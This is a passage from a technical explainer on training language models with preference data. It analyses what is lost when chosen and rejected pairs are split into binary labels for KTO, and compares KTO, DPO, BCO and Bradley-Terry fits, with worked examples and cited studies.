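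*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies a condition under which the split scores and the Bradley-Terry rewards agree. Suppose that, given the prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. Then the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

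A classifier trained on split labels estimates this same ratio, so in this case it recovers the rewards and preserves the differences between them. The condition is the naive assumption of Ethayarajh and colleagues. If it were true, splitting would not damage the target.

Judged pairs generally violate it, because which response loses depends on which one wins. In the three-response example with equally likely opponents, the loser is the weak response 42% of the time when the strong response wins and 78% of the time when the weak response wins, since the weak response rarely beats anything but its own copy.

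A developer can build a dataset that meets the condition, for instance by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the response, which may not be what the developer wants. Editing a bad response to make a good one breaks the condition, because the two texts depend heavily on each other. The same paper gives this as a case where even the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly.

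### Who lost to whom

After the split, a row no longer shows which other response its response was compared with. Some of this information would have gone unused anyway. Hamilton and colleagues explain that under the Bradley-Terry model, once the schedule of matches is fixed, each competitor's number of wins contains all the information the results provide about strength. Splitting keeps the wins, as True labels, and the number of matches, as the total number of rows, but it removes the schedule, which records who was matched with whom.

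The choice of which responses to compare doesn't affect the ranking when all responses to a prompt face the same distribution of opponents. A Bradley-Terry fit must match each response's predicted number of wins to its observed number. When the opponents are the same, it can predict more wins for a response only by giving it a higher score, so it ranks responses by win rate. A classifier trained on split labels produces the same ranking.

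Split labels can produce the wrong ranking when responses face opponents of different quality. Suppose annotators compare two excellent responses (reward 2) mostly with each other, and a middling response (reward 0) mostly with a poor one (reward −2). The excellent responses win about half their comparisons and the middling one wins 88%, so a classifier trained on split labels ranks the middling response highest. A Bradley-Terry fit gets the order right if the excellent responses are compared with the middling one often enough. Developers could produce comparisons like these by pairing responses of similar quality.

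The win rate of an individual response is an idealization, because in a typical preference dataset each response appears in only one comparison, giving $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot. A network learns from preference data by treating similar responses alike. The win rate it learns against a "random opponent" is therefore an average over the opponents of every response it fails to tell apart, including responses to other prompts.

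### Cycles

Splitting pairs loses cyclic preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, but so does a Bradley-Terry fit. Reversing all three results doesn't change the Bradley-Terry scores, because each response has as many wins as before. If each response wins 80% of the time against the next one and the opponents are equally likely, both methods give all three the same score.

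*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the alternatives by Borda count, whatever the preferences are. Borda count is a voting rule that here scores each alternative by its average probability of beating the others. The split scores are also based on this average. The argument from win counts extends the result to any distribution of opponents that is the same for all responses.

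Keeping the pairs whole leaves other methods available. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* also considers fitting a model to whole triples of prompt, winner and loser. If the model is flexible enough, it recovers every preference probability, even when preferences are cyclic. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss instead gives the scores with the smallest KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over the compared pairs.

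*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests this on artificial data with 16 possible responses. One dataset follows a Bradley-Terry model. The other does not, but the same Bradley-Terry scores fit it best. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approach these best-fitting scores on both datasets. The average error in the predicted probabilities falls to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset but stays at 6.6 points on the second, where no set of scores can fully fit the preferences. Training with DPO or an ordinary reward model can therefore introduce this error even before the pairs are split.

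### The size of the gap

A Bradley-Terry model uses how often similar responses beat each other to estimate how much better the winner of a pair was. Splitting the pairs into separate labels compresses these estimated differences, as the three-response example shows.

Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the winner, and a True or False label discards that information. This may matter less if the goal is a ranking. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can significantly improve estimates of the true order, though a better ranking does not imply a better estimate of the gaps between items.

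Disagreement among annotators is ambiguous even when they compare whole pairs. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall balance of preference, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many annotators had no strict preference. For example, when anonymous annotators split evenly on a pair, half may firmly prefer each response, everyone may be choosing at random, or everyone may think the two are tied but have no button for a tie. All three cases produce the same data.

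Asking the same annotator twice separates the first case from the other two. With firm camps, two annotators disagree half the time, but each annotator always repeats their own choice. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties. Both remedies depend on how the data is collected, so splitting doesn't cause this problem. But splitting makes the first remedy harder, because checking whether someone repeated a choice requires knowing which two responses they compared.

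The same applies to differences in how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but the few who need it need it badly. Training on pairs teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, and split labels would do the same.

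### Prompts of unequal difficulty

If one pair has responses rated 9 and 7, and a pair for a different prompt has responses rated 4 and 2, splitting the pairs labels the response rated 7 as bad and the response rated 4 as good. The same happens with the similar pairs from *AIR*.

Scoring the response rated 4 above the one rated 7 does no harm by itself, because a language model never has to choose between answers to different prompts. It becomes a problem when the training method fits both labels with a single measure of quality. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the difference within each pair. The winner is rated 2 points higher in both pairs, so any score that rises with the rating predicts both results. A classifier that scores responses by their rating alone must fit four separate labels, and no cutoff gets all four right. Logistic regression on the four rows gives a slope of 0.30 points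 of score per rating point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that slope gives the response rated 9 only a 64% chance of beating the one rated 7, although the better-rated response won every comparison in the data.

Statisticians use matched pairs to avoid this problem. Suppose a response's quality is the sum of a prompt part with variance 4 and a response part with variance 1. The difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt has variance 1 + 1 = 2, because the prompt part cancels. The difference between responses to different prompts has variance 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, so an experimenter who compares answers across prompts needs five times as many comparisons to estimate an average difference with the same precision.

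The good and bad pools contain the same prompts, so the difference between their average quality equals the average difference within pairs. An analyst who ignored the pairing would get the same estimate of this difference but overstate its standard error by a factor of about 2.2. A classifier doesn't compare averages, however, and ignoring the pairing in logistic regression changes the estimate itself.

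### The same problem in medical statistics

Medical researchers often match each patient who has a disease (a case) with a similar person who doesn't (a control), and ask whether some exposure was more common among the cases. They usually analyse these pairs with conditional logistic regression, which models the probability that a particular person in the pair is the case, given that exactly one of them is. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability for a preference pair, with the chosen response as the case and the rejected one as the control.

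Hamilton and colleagues give a derivation that shows what the conditioning achieves. Let each response pass or fail a test with probability $\sigma(\lambda - \delta)$, where $\lambda$ is its quality and $\delta$ the difficulty of the prompt. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. Now keep only the cases in which exactly one of two responses passes. The probability that it was the first is

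$$\frac{e^{\lambda_1}}{e^{\lambda_1} + e^{\lambda_2}}$$

and $\delta$ has dropped out. For qualities of 2 and 0 and a difficulty of 0, the pass rates are 88% and 50%. At a difficulty of 5 they fall to 4.7% and 0.7%. If exactly one response passes, it is the better one 88% of the time at either difficulty.

*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, warns that ignoring individual matching usually biases the odds ratio towards 1, which means no effect. An example with invented numbers shows how this would happen with preference pairs. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems, where 90% of responses show their working, and half are small talk, where 10% do. When only one response in a pair shows its working, the judge picks it 80% of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1. Otherwise the judge picks at random.

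After splitting, 55.4% of the desirable pool and 44.6% of the undesirable pool show their working. The odds ratio between the pools is 1.54, far below 4. In most pairs, both responses show their working or neither does, so these pairs add equal numbers to the two pools and dilute the difference. They don't affect the Bradley-Terry estimate for this feature, because it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's.

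### When a reward model can learn the baseline

A classifier that takes the prompt as input can recover most of what is lost in this example. Among maths problems alone, 95.4% of the chosen responses and 84.6% of the rejected ones show their working, for an odds ratio of 3.78. The odds ratio is the same for small-talk prompts. The rest of the shortfall comes from averaging over opponents, which compresses the ratio.

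A reward model reads the prompt along with the response, and nothing restricts the level of its scores. It can therefore learn a baseline for each prompt, subtracting 8 from the ratings in the first pair above and 3 from those in the second. All four labels then make sense. The mathematics is simple if the model can set the baseline $b$ separately for every pair. The loss on the two rows is

$$-\log \sigma(s_w + b) - \log \sigma(-s_l - b)$$

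which is smallest at $b = -(s_w + s_l)/2$, halfway between the two scores. Substituting that value gives

$$-2 \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_w - s_l}{2}\right)$$

This is twice the Bradley-Terry loss with the score difference halved. It therefore depends on the difference between the two scores in a pair, even though the loss handles each row separately. To compensate for the halving, the model learns differences twice as large as the true ones.

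| Analysis of the invented data | Odds ratio for showing the working |
|---|---|
| Split rows, prompt ignored | 1.54 |
| Split rows, type of prompt included | 3.78 |
| Pairs kept whole | 4 |
| Split rows, separate baseline for every pair | 16 |

The 16 is an example of what medical statisticians call the sparse data problem. Kuo, Duan and Grady (2018), in *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, explain that estimates become biased when there are many matched sets with few people in each. Statisticians addressed this with conditional logistic regression. For a reward model, the doubling is fairly harmless because it preserves the order and relative spacing of the scores, and a developer can divide them by two. A network that sees each prompt only once during training is also unlikely to memorize a separate baseline for it. It has to predict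 the baseline from the text of the prompt, so its result is closer to the second row of the table, or to the first if it predicts badly.

Kuo and colleagues also show when ignoring the matches is safe. They simulated studies that matched each case to a control of similar age, with a true odds ratio of 1.5 for the exposure. They then compared conditional logistic regression with an ordinary regression that ignored the matches but adjusted for age. When exposed people were on average 5 or 10 years older than unexposed people, the two methods gave similar estimates and were about equally likely to detect the effect. When the gap was 20 years, the ordinary regression underestimated the effect by more than 5%.

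Age is easy to adjust for because it is a single number. STROBE advises treating every matched set separately when people are matched by family, neighbourhood or friendship, which no short list of variables can describe. Prompts seem closer to families than to ages in this respect. But a reward model receives the whole prompt as input, whereas an epidemiologist may know only that two people are siblings. How well a network predicts the baseline has to be measured, and probably varies with the range of prompts.

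### Why an implied reward is less free

Methods that train the language model directly, without a reward model, use the implied reward $u = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. Its level isn't free, because the language model's probabilities for all possible responses must add up to one. Written in terms of the implied rewards, this requirement is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

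Adding a constant $c$ to every implied reward for a prompt would multiply the sum by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the equation would no longer hold. A reward model can raise all its scores for a prompt at once, but a language model can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

The ideal scores for split labels also violate the equation. When the opponents come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the average chance of winning is one half, since every comparison has one winner and one loser. But the equation uses the average odds, $w/(1-w)$, and odds grow faster and faster as the chance of winning rises. Their average therefore exceeds 1 unless all responses are equally good. In the three-response example, the odds are 3.71, 1 and 0.27, with an average of 1.66. A smaller $\beta$ increases the excess.

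A language model that can produce only these three responses cannot match the rewards the classifier would reach without the constraint. Minimizing the classifier's loss under the constraint gives implied rewards of about 0.67, −0.21 and −1.41. The order stays the same, but the two gaps shrink from 1.31 each to 0.88 and 1.20. DPO can still reach its optimum, which requires only gaps of 2 and 2. Implied rewards of 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04 have those gaps and satisfy the constraint.

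Language models can produce a vast number of responses, so the constraint hardly limits any one of them. A response with a probability of $e^{-100}$ under the reference model could reach an implied reward of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ before its probability hit one. The constraint does limit groups of similar responses, and training affects these together, because a network that makes one polite and correct answer more likely does the same for others like it. If 80% of the reference model's answers to an easy question are good, training can multiply their total probability by at most 1.25. If it raises them all by the same factor, their implied reward can't exceed 0.022 at $\beta = 0.1$. For a hard question with 20% good answers, the factor is at most 5 and the limit is 0.16. So however clearly the labels favour a good answer to the easy question, its implied reward must stay below what a good answer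 to the hard question could reach.

The missing quantity is the prompt baseline $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO. A loss on single rows has to estimate it, replace it or omit it.

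## How does KTO score a response without its partner?

KTO compares each response with a reference point instead of a partner. This reference point measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. In practice, KTO uses the same number for every response in a batch, regardless of the prompt.

### The loss, term by term

Let $u = \beta\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ be the implied reward, as before, and $z_0$ the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss on one row as

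$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(u - \beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta z_0 - u)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and average it over all rows. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each label counts, and both are 1 by default. A desirable response that sits exactly on the reference point then has a loss of 0.5. Its loss falls towards 0 as its implied reward climbs and rises towards 1 as it sinks. For an undesirable response the two directions are swapped.

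The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the curve flattens. At $\beta = 0.1$, a desirable response's loss falls to 0.1 when its log-ratio is 22 above the reference point, compared with 4.4 above at $\beta = 0.5$.

The reference point is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model for the prompt, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses. A desirable response therefore scores well if training has raised its probability more than it has raised a typical response's.

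### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between gambles. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, care less about each extra dollar the further they are from that point, and mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. Their 1992 experiments gave a median value of $g^{0.88}$ for a gain of $g$ dollars and $-2.25\,g^{0.88}$ for a loss of the same amount. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100 is worth \$60 on average, but a person with these median values would give it up for about \$30.

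KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. KTO keeps little of loss aversion, because the default weights are equal and each weight is tied to a label. A desirable response gets $\lambda_D$ even when it is below the reference point and counts as a loss.

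Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people's value function for text is almost certainly different from their value function for money. Prospect theory is therefore best read as the source of the shape of KTO's loss, and evidence that this shape works has to come from training results.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing the KL divergence properly would mean sampling fresh responses from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO reuses responses it already has. It takes the $m$ rows that a device processes together (a microbatch), matches each prompt with the next row's response, and matches the last prompt with the first response. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched texts, or zero if the average is negative:

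$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

If four mismatched texts have log-ratios of 8, 3, −1 and 2, the reference point for all four rows is their average, 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use each prompt's own response because people often picked it as a clear example of good or bad, so its implied reward may be extreme.

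The estimate is biased for two reasons. Clamping at zero pushes it up. If the average were 4 half the time and −4 the other half, the clamped estimate would average 2 instead of 0. Clamping also makes the estimate vary less and keeps it non-negative, like a true KL divergence. The mismatched texts can push the estimate down because they don't come from the model being trained. A model that has learned to avoid a bad response may give it a lower probability after any prompt, which makes the average too small. The net direction of the bias therefore depends on the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the estimate by noting that people also judge by the examples they have seen recently.

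A developer can skip the estimate and set $z_0$ to zero if the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the responses that KTO will treat as desirable. During KTO, the model then mostly learns to move probability away from undesirable responses and spread it thinly elsewhere, so the KL estimate soon approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the estimate is necessary if the reference model was not fine-tuned first or was fine-tuned on other data.

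A small microbatch makes the estimate noisy. Hugging Face recommends at least four rows per step and warns that building up a large effective batch over several steps doesn't help. Splitting pairs adds another risk, because if the two halves are in adjacent rows, the shift matches the prompt with its own rejected response instead of a response to a different prompt.

Recent papers use the name KTO but define the reference point differently. In *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), it is the batch average for the chosen responses only, using log-probabilities averaged over tokens. A typical chosen response is therefore at the reference point instead of above it. *Bathys* (2026), which describes a family of AI search agents, averages the KL divergence over the prompts in the dataset and uses a microbatch of one, so there is no second response to borrow. Results for "KTO" may therefore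 come from somewhat different losses.

### One number for every prompt

The exact reference point would solve the problem of the prompt baseline. Suppose the model's implied rewards equal some reward minus the baseline, $u(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO. Averaging both sides over the model's own responses to the prompt gives $\beta z_0(x) = \bar r(x) - \beta\log Z(x)$, where $\bar r(x)$ is their average reward. Subtracting one from the other,

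$$u(x,y) - \beta z_0(x) = r(x,y) - \bar r(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ has cancelled, as it does in DPO. Each response is compared with the model's average response to the same prompt, which is arguably a better opponent than one rejected response.

A reference point shared by the whole batch doesn't cancel $Z(x)$. In the earlier example, 80% of answers to the easy prompt were good, compared with 20% for the hard one. If training makes every answer good and raises the probability of all good answers to a prompt by the same factor, their log-ratios are log 1.25, or 0.22, for the easy prompt and log 5, or 1.61, for the hard one. Each prompt's exact reference point equals its log-ratio, so the difference between them should be zero for both prompts. Using the shared average of 0.92 instead makes this difference 0.69 too low for the easy prompt and 0.69 too high for the hard one.

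At $\beta = 0.1$, these errors amount to only 0.07 in implied reward and hardly matter, but they grow with the log-ratios, which can differ by tens between long responses.

An error in the reference point changes the size of an update but not its direction. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so it always makes a response labelled desirable more likely and one labelled undesirable less likely. If a good response was labelled undesirable because it lost to a better one, KTO would make it less likely even with a perfect reference point.

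KTO's gradient doesn't pass through the KL term, so nothing in the update directly discourages the model from raising the reward of a desirable response bluntly. This limits an argument that Ethayarajh and colleagues make for the reference point. They argue that a blunt increase also raises the KL divergence, so the loss doesn't improve and the model has to learn exactly what makes the response desirable. The rising reference point can only affect the update indirectly, by keeping the response on the steep part of the curve, where updates are larger.

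The KTO paper proves that shifting a reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged but changes the value that people get from the responses. The paper gives this as one reason why fitting preferences, as DPO does, need not maximize human utility. The proof shifts the reward but keeps the reference point fixed. If the reference point were the average reward for the prompt, it would shift by the same amount and the two shifts would cancel, so the result depends on the reference point not changing with the prompt.

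Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, use the average implied reward of the batch's own responses as the reference point, instead of estimating it from mismatched texts. Their models generate text by refining all of it in parallel, so even the probability of one response has to be estimated by random sampling. They prove that the batch average minimizes the resulting noise among all reference points shared by a batch. The proof doesn't show how well one reference point works for many different prompts.

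With split pairs, however, if a batch contains only the two halves of one pair, their version puts the reference point midway between the two responses' implied rewards. The chosen response is then $(u_w - u_l)/2$ above it and the rejected one the same distance below, so the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, as in DPO. Each additional pair in the batch makes the loss depend more on responses to other prompts.

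### One pair under both losses

Both losses raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, and they differ in how strongly. DPO gives both responses the weight $\beta\,\sigma(u_l - u_w)$. KTO gives each response its own weight,

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\big(1 - \sigma(s)\big), \qquad s = u - \beta z_0$$

with $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ for $\lambda$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratios are 20 for the chosen response and 10 for the rejected one, and the reference point is 5. The implied rewards are 2 and 1, so DPO's weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-1)$, or 0.027. For KTO, the chosen response has $s = 1.5$ and a weight of 0.015, while the rejected one has $s = 0.5$ and a weight of 0.024. KTO lowers the rejected response more strongly than it raises the chosen one because the rejected one is closer to the reference point.

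The table adds three other cases with the same reference point.

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | DPO weight on each | KTO weight on chosen | KTO weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| −5 | −15 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.027 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

In the first three rows the chosen response scores 10 higher than the rejected one, so DPO's weight stays the same. KTO's weights depend on where the pair lies relative to the batch. In the third row KTO gives almost no weight to either response, although the rejected one is far above the reference point and should be below it because it is labeled bad.

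In the last row, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO's weight nearly triples, while KTO's two weights only swap. KTO therefore lowers the rejected response less strongly at 20 than it did at 10, even though that response now needs to be lowered further.

When training starts, all log-ratios are zero, and the weights are 0.05 for DPO and 0.025 for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO and suggest starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hugging Face advises a lower rate, at most $10^{-6}$ for most models when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Bathys* reports training at $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

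### Why the update vanishes

KTO's weight is largest, at $\beta/4$, for a response at the reference point, and it shrinks towards zero in both directions. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.025 at the reference point, 0.010 at a log-ratio 20 away and 0.0007 at 50 away. A small weight is sensible for a response that is already far on the correct side for its label, and DPO also stops training on pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Unusually, KTO also gives almost no weight to responses that are very far on the wrong side.

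Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons why a desirable response may have a very low implied reward. It may be mislabelled, in which case KTO does well to ignore it. Or it may be correctly labelled but hard to learn, in which case KTO ignores something the model needs and underfits. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs to reduce the risk of underfitting. In the formula, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the weight of a response 50 away from the reference point from 0.0007 to 0.0024.

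The loss treats the two cases the same because it measures only the disagreement between the model and the label. At the start of training, every response has a log-ratio of zero, so mislabelled rows count as much as correct ones. A wrong label can lose its influence only after the model has learned the opposite from other rows.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) study the same effect in losses on whole pairs in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They prove that a flipped pair keeps its influence on DPO however strongly the model's scores contradict the label, because the pair's weight then approaches its maximum, $\beta$. They find the same weakness in four variants of DPO but don't include KTO in the theorem. Their remedy multiplies a flipped pair's gradient by a power of $\sigma(u_w - u_l)$. If the power is 1, the weight becomes $\beta\,\sigma(u_w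 - u_l)\,\sigma(u_l - u_w)$, which has the same form as KTO's weight, with the partner's score in place of the reference point.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply KTO's sigmoid curve directly to pairs, with the loss $\ell = 1 - \sigma(u_w - u_l)$. The losses for a pair and for the same pair flipped always add up to 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss is therefore

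$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,(1-\ell) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the updates are 60% as large on average but point the same way. DPO's loss doesn't have this property. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with reference responses. These are the win rates:

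| Loss on whole pairs | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

So a developer can get this protection against wrong labels without splitting the pairs, and keeping them makes it more reliable. Nishimori and colleagues prove that for pairs, unequal error rates for the two possible labels are equivalent to equal ones, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. Split rows can't be swapped this way, so the cancellation requires good and bad responses to be mislabelled at the same rate. When 80% of responses are good, splitting mislabels 40% of the good responses and 10% of the bad ones.

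Nishimori and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss recovers the order of the rewards but not their size, a limitation that applies in either format.

### When annotators disagree

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a theorem about contradictory preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer A, and the rest prefer answer B, with $p$ above one half. With enough training, DPO reaches

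$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

If the reference model gives B a high enough probability relative to A, the trained model still produces B more often, even though the majority prefers A. KTO with equal weights always ends up producing A.

With a 60% majority and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so B, the minority answer, stays ahead only if the reference model made it more than 58 times as likely as A. If B was 100 times as likely, DPO raises A from 1% to 37%. The table shows this threshold for other values.

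| Majority | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |

At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the problem arises only if the split is nearly even or the reference model heavily favours the minority answer. Two particular paragraphs can easily differ in probability by a factor of more than 58, but a user would probably never see either exact text. The ratio matters more when comparing kinds of answer, such as agreeing or refusing.

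Even then, DPO's implied reward matches the annotators' preferences, with A higher than B by log 1.5 in the 60% case. (The main text of the KTO paper states the reverse, but the proof in its appendix supports this.) B remains more probable because of the KL penalty, which a developer can weaken by lowering $\beta$.

KTO's answer follows from a short calculation. If a response is labelled desirable with probability $q$ and both weights are 1, its expected loss is

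$$q\,\big[1-\sigma(s)\big] + (1-q)\,\sigma(s) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(s)$$

Each update holds the reference point fixed, and the loss then keeps falling as $s$ rises whenever $q$ is above one half. Answer A has $q = 0.6$, so every update raises it on average, and answer B has $q = 0.4$, so every update lowers it. This doesn't stop at any finite implied reward. Even a 51% majority for A would therefore end with the model always giving A, however unlikely A was under the reference model. The vanishing updates slow this down, and training normally stops long before that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that letting the majority decide everything conflicts with many theories of fairness.

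The guarantee also depends on the equal weights. With $\lambda_D = 1.5$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, which the KTO paper's guidelines allow for pools of equal size, if 55% of people prefer A, KTO pushes up the probability of both answers, with a stronger push for A.

*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* presents the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but the theorem is about disagreement over a single pair. In an evenly balanced cycle, $q$ is one half for every response, and KTO's updates cancel.

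The calculation applies to all split data, not only to contradictory pairs. A classifier with a logarithmic loss can distinguish a response that wins 51% of its comparisons from one that wins 99%. KTO pushes the second response harder, but its loss sets no final level for either. Whether KTO pushes a response up or down depends only on whether that response wins more than half its comparisons. In the earlier example, KTO would therefore make the better response (the answer about Norway's capital) less likely and the worse one (the proof) more likely.

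### Removing parts of the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks), and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
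|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Logarithmic curve, $-\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, $\lambda_D = 1.75$ | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points and the BBH score by 3.6, which is weak evidence that the reference point matters. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. A four-point drop would then be eight questions, well within chance. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, twice as much as removing the reference point did.

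The shape of the curve made more difference. With the straight line, the weight never shrinks, so training keeps pushing on responses it has already dealt with, and the BBH score collapsed. With the logarithmic curve, which DPO also uses, KTO scored within 2.5 points of DPO in every column. KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment seems to come mostly from the sigmoid curve, not from replacing the partner with a reference point. Nishimori and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the sigmoid curve beat DPO on whole pairs even before they flipped any labels. Both experiments used small models, and the ablations report one result for each version.

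Liu and colleagues, who include two of KTO's creators, later changed the reference model as well. Instead of keeping it frozen, they updated it every few training steps, or at every step, to match the trained model's weights from one step earlier. For each token, they also limited the ratio they used in training, between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model, to between 0.22 and 4.48. They justify this with prospect theory's claim, which KTO leaves out, that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones.

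On instruction-following, models trained on fresh responses had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of models trained on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, training on the fixed dataset matched training on fresh responses, and most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. For KTO, the gradient suggests a simpler explanation than human perception. Log-ratios measured against a recent copy of the model stay small, so fewer responses reach the range where the updates vanish. That can't be the whole explanation, because the changes helped DPO about as much, and DPO keeps training on pairs the model ranks badly wrong.

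## Can other losses make up for the missing partner?

KTO replaces the missing partner with one number shared by the whole batch. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) also uses one shared number but chooses it to keep the loss close to DPO's. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) matches each response with a new partner from the other pool. BCO and AOT both work on split pairs, but both have problems when prompts differ.

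### Cross-entropy as an upper bound on DPO

The simplest way to train on True and False labels is to treat the implied reward as a classifier's score and minimize the cross-entropy, which is the usual log loss. The two rows from one split pair have a combined loss of

$$-\log\sigma(u_w) - \log\sigma(-u_l) = \log\big(1+e^{-u_w}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{u_l}\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{u_l-u_w} + e^{-u_w} + e^{u_l}\big)$$

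DPO's loss on the same pair is $\log(1+e^{u_l-u_w})$. The cross-entropy has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always larger. Jung and colleagues prove this and base BCO on it. The cross-entropy is a sum with one term per row, so a developer can lower an upper bound on the DPO loss without knowing which responses were compared.

The cross-entropy is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it can be far above it. If the implied rewards of a pair's good and bad responses are 1 and −1, the DPO loss is 0.127 and the cross-entropy is 0.627. If the rewards are 5 and 3, their difference is still 2, so the DPO loss is still 0.127, but the cross-entropy is 3.055.

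A high loss does no harm by itself, since training follows the gradient, but the gradient changes too. For rewards of 5 and 3, DPO raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, each with a weight of $0.12\beta$. Cross-entropy lowers the rejected response with a weight of $0.95\beta$ and raises the chosen one with a weight of only $0.007\beta$. Most of this update pulls the pair's overall reward level towards zero, although that level has no bearing on which response is better.

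### The reward shift

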